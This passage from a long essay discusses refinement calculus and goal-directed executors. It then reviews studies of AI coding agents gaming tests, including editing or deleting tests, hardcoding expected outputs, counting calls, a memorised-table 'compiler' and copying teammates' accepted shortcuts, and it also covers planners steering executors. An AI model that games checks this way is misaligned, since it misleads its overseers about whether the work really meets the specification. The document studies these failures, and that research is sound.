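The refinement calculus, a programming method that the computer scientist Ralph-Johan Back introduced in his 1978 doctoral thesis, requires every permitted choice to be acceptable from the start. A programmer begins with a specification of what a program must achieve and turns it into executable code in steps, each of which must preserve everything the specification guarantees.

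Partway through, a program can be a mixture of the two. The grammar of *ArcAngel*, a language for writing refinement tactics, puts specifications next to ordinary commands. A specification has the form

variables : [condition before, condition after],

and it allows any code that makes the second condition true whenever the first one holds at the start, while changing only the listed variables. A computer can run the commands but not the specifications, which someone still has to replace with code.

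For the shop's billing program, a specification might be

total : [prices known, total within 0.01 of the exact taxed sum].

For the two items in the shop's test, the exact sum is 2.352, so 2.35 and 2.36 both satisfy the specification. A shop owner who needs 2.35 should have asked for the exact sum rounded once to the nearest penny.

Computer scientists call this kind of freedom demonic, because the client has to accept whatever the programmer chooses. A client writing a specification has to consider every program that would satisfy it, including the worst one. A planner that expects to make the choices itself needs only one good refinement, but a planner writing for a goal-blind executor has to consider every refinement the plan allows, as the client does.

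The programmer may still need a lot of skill to find code that fits the specification. But if the specification includes everything the client cares about, the programmer does not need to know what the client wants the program for. The calculus also allows a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, but nobody has a comparable proof that a loan is "suitable".

### Unlisted harms and stronger executors

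The test of whether F lies inside G is reliable only to the extent that G captures what the founder would accept. If the founder defines success as having the money by June, G includes outcomes in which the executor misled the bank. Every refinement may then pass the test, making the selection needed zero, even though the founder would reject many of the results. Similarly, the agents that Huang and colleagues tested finished their tasks but broke limits that nobody had told them about.

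In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player pushes boxes into place and can never pull them. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) describes a planner whose high-level actions each push one box into a hole. If its high-level description lacked a certain term, the agent could store one box but push another into a corner on the way, where it would be stuck and the game would be lost. The step would still meet its own definition of success, because the description could not record what had happened to the second box.

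G can also miss harms that leave no trace in the final state. If it lists only what must be true at the end, the finished clinic satisfies it whether the executor got the building by threatening a rival bidder or by making a better offer. The planner can include past events in its description of the state, but it must first think of which events to record.

F depends on the executor's repertoire. Suppose that all 64 ways of opening the clinic are acceptable, and the planner gives the plan to a stronger executor that knows one more refinement of each step, such as forging patient forecasts. The founder would not accept any of these extra refinements. The executor now has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 ways to carry out the plan, of which still only 64 are acceptable. If it chose at random, it would succeed 51 percent of the time instead of always. The selection needed rises from 0 to almost 1 bit, even though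 the plan is the same.

If an executor gains new abilities and keeps its old ones, F can grow but not shrink. A larger F is more likely to overlap G but less likely to lie entirely inside it. A stronger executor may therefore succeed with a plan that was hopeless for a weaker one, but it may also do harm with a plan that was safe whatever the weaker one chose. For example, an executor told to "fix the failing tests" has little room to do harm if it can edit only the part of the billing program that rounds the tax, but if it can also edit the tests, it can delete them.

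A stronger executor may also be better at seeing which refinements the founder would reject, and may avoid them. The outcome then depends on the executor's judgment, which the plan was supposed to make unnecessary. The planner can instead block the new refinements, for instance by making the test files read-only.

Either way, the planner has to know what the executor can do. The theorems about sound abstraction assume that someone has written down every refinement of every step. Nobody has such a list for an office manager or for a language model that invents its refinements as it goes. A planner can often still find one refinement that would work, but it can't show that all of them would without a reliable upper limit on what the executor might do.

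## Does filling in the details amount to pursuing a goal?

When only some ways of carrying out a step are acceptable and the planner has not singled them out, the executor has to. An executor that rolls a die will often get this wrong. One that keeps getting it right seems to need some idea of what the plan is for. This suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Some refinements of a coarse step defeat the plan's purpose.
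2. Nothing in the plan identifies those refinements.
3. To avoid them reliably, an executor must use information about the purpose and about what each refinement would lead to.
4. An executor that chooses in this way is goal-directed.

If all four are true, a coarse plan moves part of the pursuit of the goal from the planner to the executor.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler illustrates the first premise with an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. If someone tells a very capable system to cure a person's cancer without harming that person, the instruction still permits it to steal resources or kidnap other people for experiments. Almost any instruction has some terrible refinement, but this hardly matters if the executor would never use it, as with a program that can only send one form to one bank. The premise therefore has to concern refinements that the executor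 can carry out and that are likely or harmful enough to matter. "Secure funding" still meets this condition, because an investor with ordinary terms can prevent the clinic from treating the patients it was meant for.

### Conventions and defaults

People leave most details out of their instructions and usually get what they want, which counts against the second premise. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Can you hold that door?" The listener knows the speaker means the door ahead, not the one they have just walked through. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) imagines a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The question is absurd because the customer has no number in mind and a normal portion will do.

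Drexler expected AI design systems to learn defaults of this kind from models of what people approve and disapprove of. The systems would include standard features without being told to, and drop options with predictably bad side effects. An executor with such defaults would not mislead the bank, since hardly any client would want it to.

Defaults narrow the choice, but they suit the typical client. A sensible default for a small business is to take the cheapest financing available, but a founder who wants to treat people who cannot pay may need more expensive financing with fewer conditions. Listeners also sometimes infer an unstated detail from context by inferring the speaker's goal.

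Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant that does this in a puzzle game, where it helps a person collect keys and unlock doors to reach one of four gems. The assistant sees the person's moves and hears one instruction, but does not know which gem the person wants. For each gem, it calculates how likely those moves and words would be if that gem were the goal. It then picks the action that it expects to require the least effort on average, weighting each gem by how likely it now is to be the goal. In one puzzle, the person asked for a red key but needed two to reach the gem, and the assistant fetched both.

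Across 30 puzzles, 97 percent of the keys and doors this assistant chose were correct. Two assistants that interpreted only the words scored 58 and 65 percent, and reaching the gem with their help took about one and a half times as many steps. No convention makes "a red key" mean two keys, so the context determined this detail only because the helper reasoned about the goal. However, the researchers had given the assistant a complete list of possible goals, and nobody has such a list for the founder of a clinic.

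### Stored methods and habits

An executor may also choose well without considering the purpose, contrary to the third premise. A bookkeeper might send every medical client to the same lender because a former boss always did. A program might learn from thousands of past applications which types of lenders suit which businesses, and copy the pattern.

In both cases somebody else did the selecting earlier. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In its example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten, so going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly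 on the left and the mouse learns of it, the mouse will go left. By contrast, a rock blocking a pipe would do nothing new if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat resembles the rock. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, though not the thermostat alone. They treat most AI systems trained by trial and reward the same way. Once training ends, the system no longer adapts, and its apparent goal comes from the training process.

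The bookkeeper's habit likewise works only while conditions resemble those in which the boss formed it. In principle someone could write down a method for every situation, but if 20 yes-or-no facts about the client and the lenders matter, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and someone has to choose a good method for each.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result that limits how far an executor can get without information about consequences. They considered an agent that can be given many different goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals. For every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

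√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n = 11 and at most about 0.07 when n = 101. The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observing which it pursues. For example, an executor might choose either to get more than three of its next ten loan applications approved or to get at most three approved. Its choice shows which it can more easily bring about, and repeating the choice with other numbers narrows the estimate of the chance of approval. An agent that does well at all such tasks must have learned what its actions lead to, even if nobody built that knowledge in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents with a narrower range of goals.

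The theorem does not cover every executor. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals due immediately after its first action while its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. They showed only that the information is present in an agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to choose. So the third premise is well supported for an executor that must handle long and varied tasks, but an executor that repeatedly arranges the same loan for different dental practices can rely on habit.

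### The step's goal and the plan's purpose

Even an executor that chooses actions by their consequences may consider only the consequences for its own step. It might try to get 500,000 by the end of June, taking at most two weeks and spending at most 1,000 in fees, and then stop. Such an executor fits the definition of goal-directed, but its goal does not extend to how the clinic turns out, let alone to controlling the world.

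A believer in Drexler's bounded services can answer the fourth premise this way. Drexler supports the answer with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, great ability can serve a small task as well as a large one. Drexler also points out that the formal conditions for rational choice are easy to meet. An agent that acts only once meets them automatically, because a single choice cannot be inconsistent with any other. We can therefore infer little about an executor's ambition from the fact that it is rational in this sense.

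The answer works if the limits restrict what the executor does and not just how much it is asked to achieve. An executor asked to get exactly 500,000 can still use increasingly drastic means to raise its chance of success from 95 to 99 percent, and then to 99.9. A deadline and a small budget leave it less room to do this, but it could still write a false forecast in an afternoon.

A bounded executor is less frightening than the word "goal-directed" may suggest. But it pursues the goal of a single step rather than the goal of the whole plan, and it can achieve the step's goal in a way that undermines the plan's.

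### Four executors of "secure funding"

Suppose the founder wants a clinic that treats people who cannot pay, and the plan's funding target is 500,000 by the end of June. Four sources are available, with these invented probabilities:

| Source | Money arrives by June | If so, clinic treats people who cannot pay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan, honest forecast | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Bank loan, inflated forecast | 85% | 30% | 25.5% |
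| Private investor | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Public grant | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |

The inflated forecast does badly in the second column because it commits the clinic to repayments that only paying patients could cover.

The simplest executor runs fixed commands that fill in a form and send it to the founder's bank. It cannot act on the words "secure funding", so somebody must first turn them into those commands. If that person chooses an honest loan application, the founder gets the intended clinic 54 percent of the time.

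Another executor looks up the type of client in a table of stored methods. The entry for small medical practices is an honest bank loan, so this executor also succeeds 54 percent of the time.

A third executor optimises the step's stated target, so it chooses the investor as the source most likely to provide the money by June. It will probably report success, but the founder gets the intended clinic only 9.5 percent of the time. Choosing among the four sources at random would raise that to 34 percent. The optimiser does badly here because the easiest money comes with the worst conditions, and it would do well in cases where the easiest money was also the best.

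The last executor asks what the funding is for. Once it knows, it compares the chances of both things happening and picks the honest loan. The fixed commands and the table led to the same loan without any such comparison, and the difference appears only when something changes:

| Executor | First choice | If that source stops lending or investing | If the founder decides to treat only paying patients |
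|---|---|---|---|
| Runs fixed commands | Honest loan | Sends the same form | Sends the same form |
| Looks up a method | Honest loan | Sends the same form until someone updates the table | Sends the same form until someone updates the table |
| Optimises the target | Investor | Switches to the inflated forecast | Keeps the investor |
| Asks about the purpose | Honest loan | Switches to the grant | Reconsiders all four |

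The founder could improve the optimiser's choice by adding two conditions to the step, that forecasts must not be inflated and that terms must not exclude people who cannot pay. The optimiser would then choose the honest loan. But if a data broker offered the whole sum in exchange for the patients' medical records, the optimiser would accept, because the offer meets both conditions and the money is almost certain to arrive.

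An executor that works from the purpose could turn the broker down, but it needs to get the purpose from the planner or infer it. It also needs to know which of several purposes to act on. The funding is for a clinic, the clinic is for treating people who cannot pay, and treating them is meant to improve the district's health. An executor that pursued only the district's health might spend the money on vaccinations and never open the clinic. If the planner's aim is harmful, an executor that works from the purpose will serve that aim in every detail and find ways around obstacles, whereas one with fixed commands would stop at the bank's first refusal.

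### When a goal explains anything

It is not always obvious from the outside which of these executors a system is. Dennett's test is whether ascribing a goal to the system helps to predict what it does. In what he called the intentional stance, an observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. This works well for chess. A typical position has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, and an observer who assumes the opponent wants to win can ignore the rest.

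One can take the same stance towards a lectern by treating it as an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Attributing this desire to the lectern doesn't help predict its behaviour, because everyone already knew it would stay put. Dennett did, however, treat thermostats as the same kind of system as a person, though a very poor example of it.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter test, the "unity condition", under which a goal explains behaviour only if it brings together cases that otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagined a sea animal that waves its tentacles and moves them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That one rule covers all its behaviour, and adding that it wants food explains nothing further. If an animal instead responds to many different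 sights and smells with many different movements, and these share only a tendency to bring it food, then the goal helps explain its behaviour.

By this standard, the executor with a table has no goal of its own, because a rule like "if the client is a medical practice, apply for a bank loan" describes what it does. The executor that optimises the target might write to investors one week, enter a competition the next and then sell the founder's car. The only thing these actions have in common is that they bring in money.

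Bennett also asked how one can tell which goal an animal has. A monkey that gives a warning call may want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or may just want them to climb a tree. To find out, one needs situations where believing in the leopard would lead them to do something other than climb. The founder has the same problem. If the easiest money was also the best in every previous job, an executor that wants the money and one that wants the clinic will have identical records. They will act differently only when an offer like the investor's arrives, so the founder would do well to test the executor with imaginary offers first.

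There is no sharp line between having a goal and lacking one. Dennett described improving a thermostat bit by bit until it can recognise shivering people, choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Similarly, a table of funding methods could acquire so many exceptions that the simplest way to predict its output would be to ask what would be good for the clinic. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether outward behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since one can usually interpret the same system as an agent in many ways.

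For a founder handing over a plan, however, whether the executor counts as pursuing a goal matters less than what it will do in a situation that nobody listed. Kenton and colleagues ask whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects, which at least addresses that concern. Trials can provide evidence, but they can't cover every such change.

Knowing an executor's goal also leaves a lot unpredicted. In another of Dennett's examples, an observer overhears a woman on the phone to someone who is coming home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. The observer can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle, without knowing the route or the traffic. Dennett thought that ignoring such details was a strength of the intentional stance. The founder can likewise predict that an executor that wants money will get it somehow, but can't predict the inflated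 forecast from the goal alone.

### Planners that anticipate their executors

A planner that knows its executor can predict how the executor will fill the gaps in a plan. Suppose the executor optimises whatever target it is given. If the planner wants the honest loan, it can write "borrow from a bank using audited forecasts". If it prefers the investor, it only has to write "get 500,000 by the end of June". A reader will see that that step allows all four sources, but this executor will choose the investor.

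People choose their words in a similar way. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, modelled a speaker who knows which mushrooms are good to eat and wants a listener to pick well. The speaker can give an instruction, which names one mushroom, or a description, which gives the value of a feature, such as how bad blue ones are. If the listener is going to make H choices, the speaker picks the words with the highest value of

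(1/H) · U(now) + (1 − 1/H) · U(later),

where U(now) is the listener's expected reward from the patch in front of them and U(later) is the average over patches they may meet afterwards. With one choice to make, only the present patch counts. With ten, later patches get nine-tenths of the weight.

In simulations, instructions worked best for a listener with few choices to make, while descriptions worked best for one who would be choosing alone for longer. When the mushroom named in an instruction was missing, the simulated listener picked at random. So a planner that supervises its executor closely can name the bank. If the executor will have to judge many offers by itself, the planner would do better to explain which terms would harm the clinic, which gives the executor part of the planner's aim.

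Researchers have also trained AI planners on what a particular executor does with their plans. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained small language models to write out reasoning for a second model, whose own training they had frozen. The second model then wrote the program or the answer. The planner's reward was

0.5 · V + 0.5 · q · u.

V is the score of the executor's result, q is a rating of the reasoning between 0 and 1, and u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. If the rating is 0.8 and the executor succeeds in two of three attempts with the reasoning and one of three without it, the second term adds 0.13. If the same reasoning instead reduces the executor's successes from one in three to none, the term subtracts 0.13. The planner is therefore penalized more for misleading reasoning that reads well than for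 equally misleading reasoning that reads badly.

On programming tasks with one of the models, training the planner raised the executor's success rate from 50.5 to 54.9 percent. When the researchers removed u, so that the planner earned credit for good reasoning whether or not it helped, the rate rose only to 51.6 percent. The gains are small, but they suggest that a plan can satisfy a grader and still suit its executor badly. The planner's reasoning was shorter than that of a planner trained on V alone, so the gains did not come from added detail.

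*Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) describes training the executor to follow a frozen planner's plans, then training the planner to write for the frozen executor. Two systems trained this way could come to share an understanding of a phrase such as "secure funding" that an outsider would not guess. Han and colleagues found no sign of a private code. On mathematics problems, their trained planners did at least as well as those trained on V alone when using their own reasoning to produce the answer. But each planner was reading its own writing, so this result is little evidence of whether an outsider would understand it.

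If a planner knows that "get 500,000 by the end of June" will lead its executor to the investor, it is unclear which of them chose the investor. The executor compared the sources and made the approach, but the planner could have written a different sentence to get a different result, and would have done so if it had wanted one. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account of intention in which an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that it believes it cannot influence, or one that it could not have foreseen. A planner that knows nothing about its executor's habits therefore does not intend the investor's terms, but one that predicts those terms and has another wording available might.

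It seems best to attribute the choice to the planner to the extent that it can predict the result and could have changed it by wording the plan differently, and to the executor to the extent that it responds to things the planner did not know. If the investor withdraws in May and the planner had not considered that possibility, the switch to an inflated forecast is the executor's choice. If the planner could predict perfectly, the executor would still compare sources, but its discretion would be only nominal.

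The four premises can therefore all be true of a plan while the planner still pursues its own goal. A coarse step needs a goal-directed executor, but a planner that understands this executor can pursue its goal through it. This is a problem for Ngo's idea of letting only the broad details of a plan through, because a planner may be able to steer its executor with those details alone. Drexler's remedy for manipulative advice does not prevent this either, because it removes the incentive to win the client's acceptance but not the incentive to word the advice so that the client applies it in a particular way. To judge such a plan, a reviewer has to know who will carry it out, and preferably see what that executor does with it in a trial.

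## How language models fill in loosely stated steps

Researchers have often tested how language models handle loose instructions, mostly on software tasks, where a computer can check the result. A model told to "fix the failing tests" can repair the program, change the tests, or write code that recognises the tests and returns the answers they expect. In the shop's billing program, such code could return 2.35 whenever the basket contains exactly two items at 1.12. The test would pass, but any rounding error would remain for every other basket.

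A bad choice like this has at least three possible explanations. The executor may have misread the purpose, for instance by taking the shop's expected figure for a typing error. It may have understood the purpose but lacked the skill to achieve it. Or it may have understood the purpose and optimised something else, such as the number of passing tests. Clearer instructions help with misreading but not with a lack of skill, and they may do little for an executor that already knows what the owner wants. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by stating everything the executor needs to know, checking whether it can do the same task under normal conditions, or asking it separately what the instruction meant.

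### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tasks whose tests they could pass only by taking a shortcut. It started with 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real open-source projects, each with a written specification and a set of tests. A language model then altered the tests to contradict the specification. In the "one-off" version it changed one expected value, so a test might require the answer 3 where the specification gives 2. In the "conflicting" version it added the wrong value alongside the right one, so a program had to give two different answers to the same question. The models being tested could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

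OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, still passed 76 percent of the one-off repairs and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting repairs, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent. Shortcuts were much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of the one-off versions. More capable models generally took more shortcuts, although Anthropic's newer models took fewer than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

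Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test, or code that counted a test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created an error code that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed. Making the test files read-only blocks only the first of these four methods. Anthropic's models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

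Zhong and colleagues also varied the instructions. All versions forbade editing the tests, but only the strictest told the agent to stop if a test was flawed and not to adapt its code to that test. The table shows the share of conflicting tasks that each model passed.

| Tasks | Model | Looser wording | Strictest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
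| Repairs to real projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Repairs to real projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

A lack of skill does not explain these results well. A correct program could not pass the tests, but a model could still write one or report the fault, and shortcuts were more common on tasks whose original versions were easier. Misreading is a plausible explanation under the looser wording, since a programmer might reasonably assume that a test shows what the owner wants. It is less plausible under the strictest wording, which includes instructions for when a test conflicts with the stated task. GPT-5's shortcut rate on the conflicting repairs also fell from 54 to 9 percent when it could end the run by flagging the task for a person, so it seems to have taken many of its shortcuts because it had no easy way to stop.

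Individual cases can still be ambiguous. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to switch a program from the old names of some settings to the new ones, but the altered test passed only if the program used the old value when both names were present. The model kept the old value and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task, and another model that reviewed its work accepted the explanation.

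### Shortcuts in 2026

Newer models still take shortcuts, though how often depends heavily on the model and the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests but not a second set, which a program meeting the specification should also pass. All the leading agents did nearly perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. One delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs rather than a program that translates code.

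Zhao and colleagues measure shortcuts by the gap between the two scores, but a program written without shortcuts could also do worse on hidden tests if it had bugs. Smaller models had larger gaps, which is consistent with either less skill or more shortcuts. The memorised table is clearer evidence of a shortcut, because an agent is unlikely to write one by mistake.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to isolating the third explanation. It gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that would raise their scores. The agents took them in 57.1 percent of runs, and instructions that drew attention to validity lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted a result after recognising that it was invalid, so they had not misread the task in any ordinary sense. The tasks were artificial and contained only three kinds of shortcut, so the rate is weak evidence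 of how often agents take shortcuts in ordinary work.

How often a model takes shortcuts depends on the opportunities a task offers as well as on the model. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no shortcuts on one set of competition mathematics problems, but signs of them in most runs on a test of how well models call software functions. Across the benchmark's tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 took an average of 1.6 shortcuts per run, and two OpenAI models took 0.3 and 0.1. GLM-5.2's usual shortcut was to look up which test items had failed and write training examples to cover them.

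Developers report similar behaviour in their system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reports that the model took shortcuts 37.5 percent of the time on impossible coding problems, and 20 percent of the time when the instructions warned against shortcuts. Both rates were lower than for earlier models. The summary also lists deleting failing tests as one thing the model did when it was too eager to finish.

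When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a related test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

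### Guessing what nobody stated

In most of these trials the instructions ruled out the bad choice, but ordinary instructions more often don't mention it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a travel assistant whose instructions describe its tone but don't tell it to mention visas or bad weather. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they measured how often models met the other ten anyway.

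In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The models were good at guessing requirements about format, such as starting with a summary (70.7 percent), but poor at guessing those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather (22.9 percent). A planner is also likely to omit conditional requirements, because the condition may not hold in the examples it considers.

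The correct guesses were unstable. When the rest of the prompt changed, success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as on stated ones. Large drops in success after a model update were also almost twice as common for unstated requirements. One 2024 update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that readers could skim, although the developers using it had changed nothing. These models are now old and newer ones may guess better, but the same problem can arise whenever an update changes a model's defaults. A planner that leaves out details because its executor usually gets them right may have to rewrite the plan after an update.

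Lack of skill explains little of this, since the models met 98.7 percent of requirements when the prompt stated them one at a time, though they met a smaller share when it stated many at once. "Misreading" is not quite the right word either, because a model can't tell from a prompt about friendly travel advice whether its writer wants weather warnings.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, tested agents that did have such evidence. In their main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a program that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but an agent can learn it by reading the records.

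Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks this way, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the files or by running experiments. When the instruction stated all five requirements, eight leading models met them all in 61 to 83 percent of tasks. With the owner's partial instruction, their success rates on the first attempt fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, dropped from 64.1 to 10.9 percent. Telling the agents to treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner needed, rather than a complete description, helped every model but did not close the gap.

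With complete instructions, the models could do much of the work they otherwise failed to do. After an unsuccessful attempt, a simulated owner described what had gone wrong, such as a double charge. The models still failed to fix 40 percent of the reported problems within two more attempts, although they had met 84 percent of those same requirements when the full instruction stated them.

The researchers also examined 100 failed runs. In 25, the agent followed a rule it had invented even though the project documented a different one. In another 21, the agent's own trial run showed the problem, but the agent did not correct it. These agents had the information but did not use it. They may not have understood what it meant, or they may have been aiming to finish, and it is unclear from the records which. Another 24 runs broke down altogether, for example because the agent repeated the same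 command until its budget ran out. These breakdowns are better evidence of a lack of skill.

### Noticing when to ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents ask about unclear instructions. They shortened 500 descriptions of software faults and had another model play a user who knew the full versions. The agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions encouraged it. When required to ask, all six models fixed significantly more faults, and Claude Sonnet 4's success rate reached 89 percent of what it was with the full descriptions.

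The harder part was noticing when a question was needed. In another experiment, the agents received either a full or a shortened description and could choose whether to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask in 44 percent of the cases with missing information when told only that questions were allowed, and in 18 percent when told that they were critical to success. Under the stronger wording, it rarely asked unnecessary questions, while Llama 3.1 asked about almost everything, including complete descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording, which looks more like a habit from training than a judgment about the task. *Ambig-SWE* cannot show whether an agent that didn't ask overlooked the gap or noticed it and carried on. More recently, *CONTRA* (2026) also reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions.

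Even a good answer helps only if the agent understands it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 projects based on real freelance jobs, each worth at least 4,000 dollars. An agent first interviewed a simulated client. The researchers then started two separate runs from this conversation, one to build the software and one to answer questions about what the client wanted. Because the runs were separate, the questions could not give the builder hints.

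GPT-6 Astra did best, with software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 projects. For two other models, the researchers also measured success without an interview and with all the requirements supplied at the start:

| Model | No interview | After an interview | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Missing information caused most of the failures without an interview, but both models still failed at least a quarter of the projects when they had all the information. The separate questions distinguish misunderstanding from later causes of failure more directly. Across the nine models tested, 6.1 to 7.8 percent of requirements were ones the model explained correctly but did not meet in its software. Misreading cannot easily account for those cases. The model may have lacked the skill or had a different aim, and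 tests of the finished software don't distinguish the two.

### Copying a teammate's shortcut

An executor can also fill a gap by copying what others have done. Vaid studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), using about 20,000 runs of AI agents on problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Every agent had instructions not to edit the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke these rules in 7 percent of runs when working alone.

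Some agents could open a shared file containing their teammates' earlier work. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw an accepted shortcut, 94 percent took one themselves, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The agents that took a shortcut wrote their own code instead of copying the teammate's. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

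The instructions and the file implied different definitions of a finished task, and most agents followed the file. If an example can override an explicit rule, it can presumably also settle a choice that a plan leaves open. An executor told to "secure funding" might inflate its forecast because the last successful application in the company's files contained an inflated one.

Vaid considers whether the example had such an effect because its label worked as permission or because its code showed agents a method they would not otherwise have tried. To separate these possibilities, Vaid kept the code the same and changed what the file said about it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the shortcut rate from 96 to 68 percent, which supports permission as a reason. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because 34 percent of agents took a shortcut even after an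 AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the examples they saw. A working shortcut with no author or label also tripled the rate among agents working alone, from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

Vaid also tested the agents with a note in the file that the test was faulty. The rate fell from 86 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some agents may have trusted the test until they read the note. Those that continued had been given the rule and told that the test was wrong, so misreading is a poor explanation for their behavior. A lack of programming skill cannot explain the difference between the groups, because they worked on the same problems with the same model.

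Agents that had seen an accepted shortcut remained more likely to take one on a new problem. When the new problem came in the same conversation with an empty file, 70 percent of them took a shortcut, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first file had also been empty. The effect nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Testing a plan on one executor at a time can therefore miss what happens when several share their work.

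Warnings from honest teammates made agents less likely to take a shortcut, but the effect was much smaller once the check had accepted one. After a warning, 20 percent of agents took the shortcut if the example had no label, and 82 percent did if it was labeled "accepted".

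## Steps that can be carried out mechanically

The clearest case of a plan that needs no judgment is what mathematicians call an effective procedure, such as long division. Anyone who does long division correctly writes the same digits in the same order, whether or not they know what the answer is for.

### Calculating with pencil and paper

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), the mathematician Alan Turing broke that work into its smallest parts to define which numbers such a person could work out by following rules.

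The person writes on a strip of paper divided into squares, with one symbol in each. Turing assumed a finite number of symbols because, with infinitely many, some would be too similar to tell apart. The person can see only a limited number of squares at once and has a finite number of "states of mind", which record how far the work has got. A simple operation changes at most one symbol or moves the person's attention to a nearby square, and may also change the state of mind. The symbols in view and the state of mind together determine the next operation.

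These limits exclude some steps that look simple. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. A reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long paper has to compare the numbers digit by digit, so "find the theorem" takes many steps.

The following rules add one to a number written in binary, starting from its right-hand digit:

| State of mind | Symbol seen | Write | Then |
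|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying | 1 | 0 | Look one square to the left and keep carrying |
| Carrying | 0 | 1 | Stop |
| Carrying | Blank | 1 | Stop |

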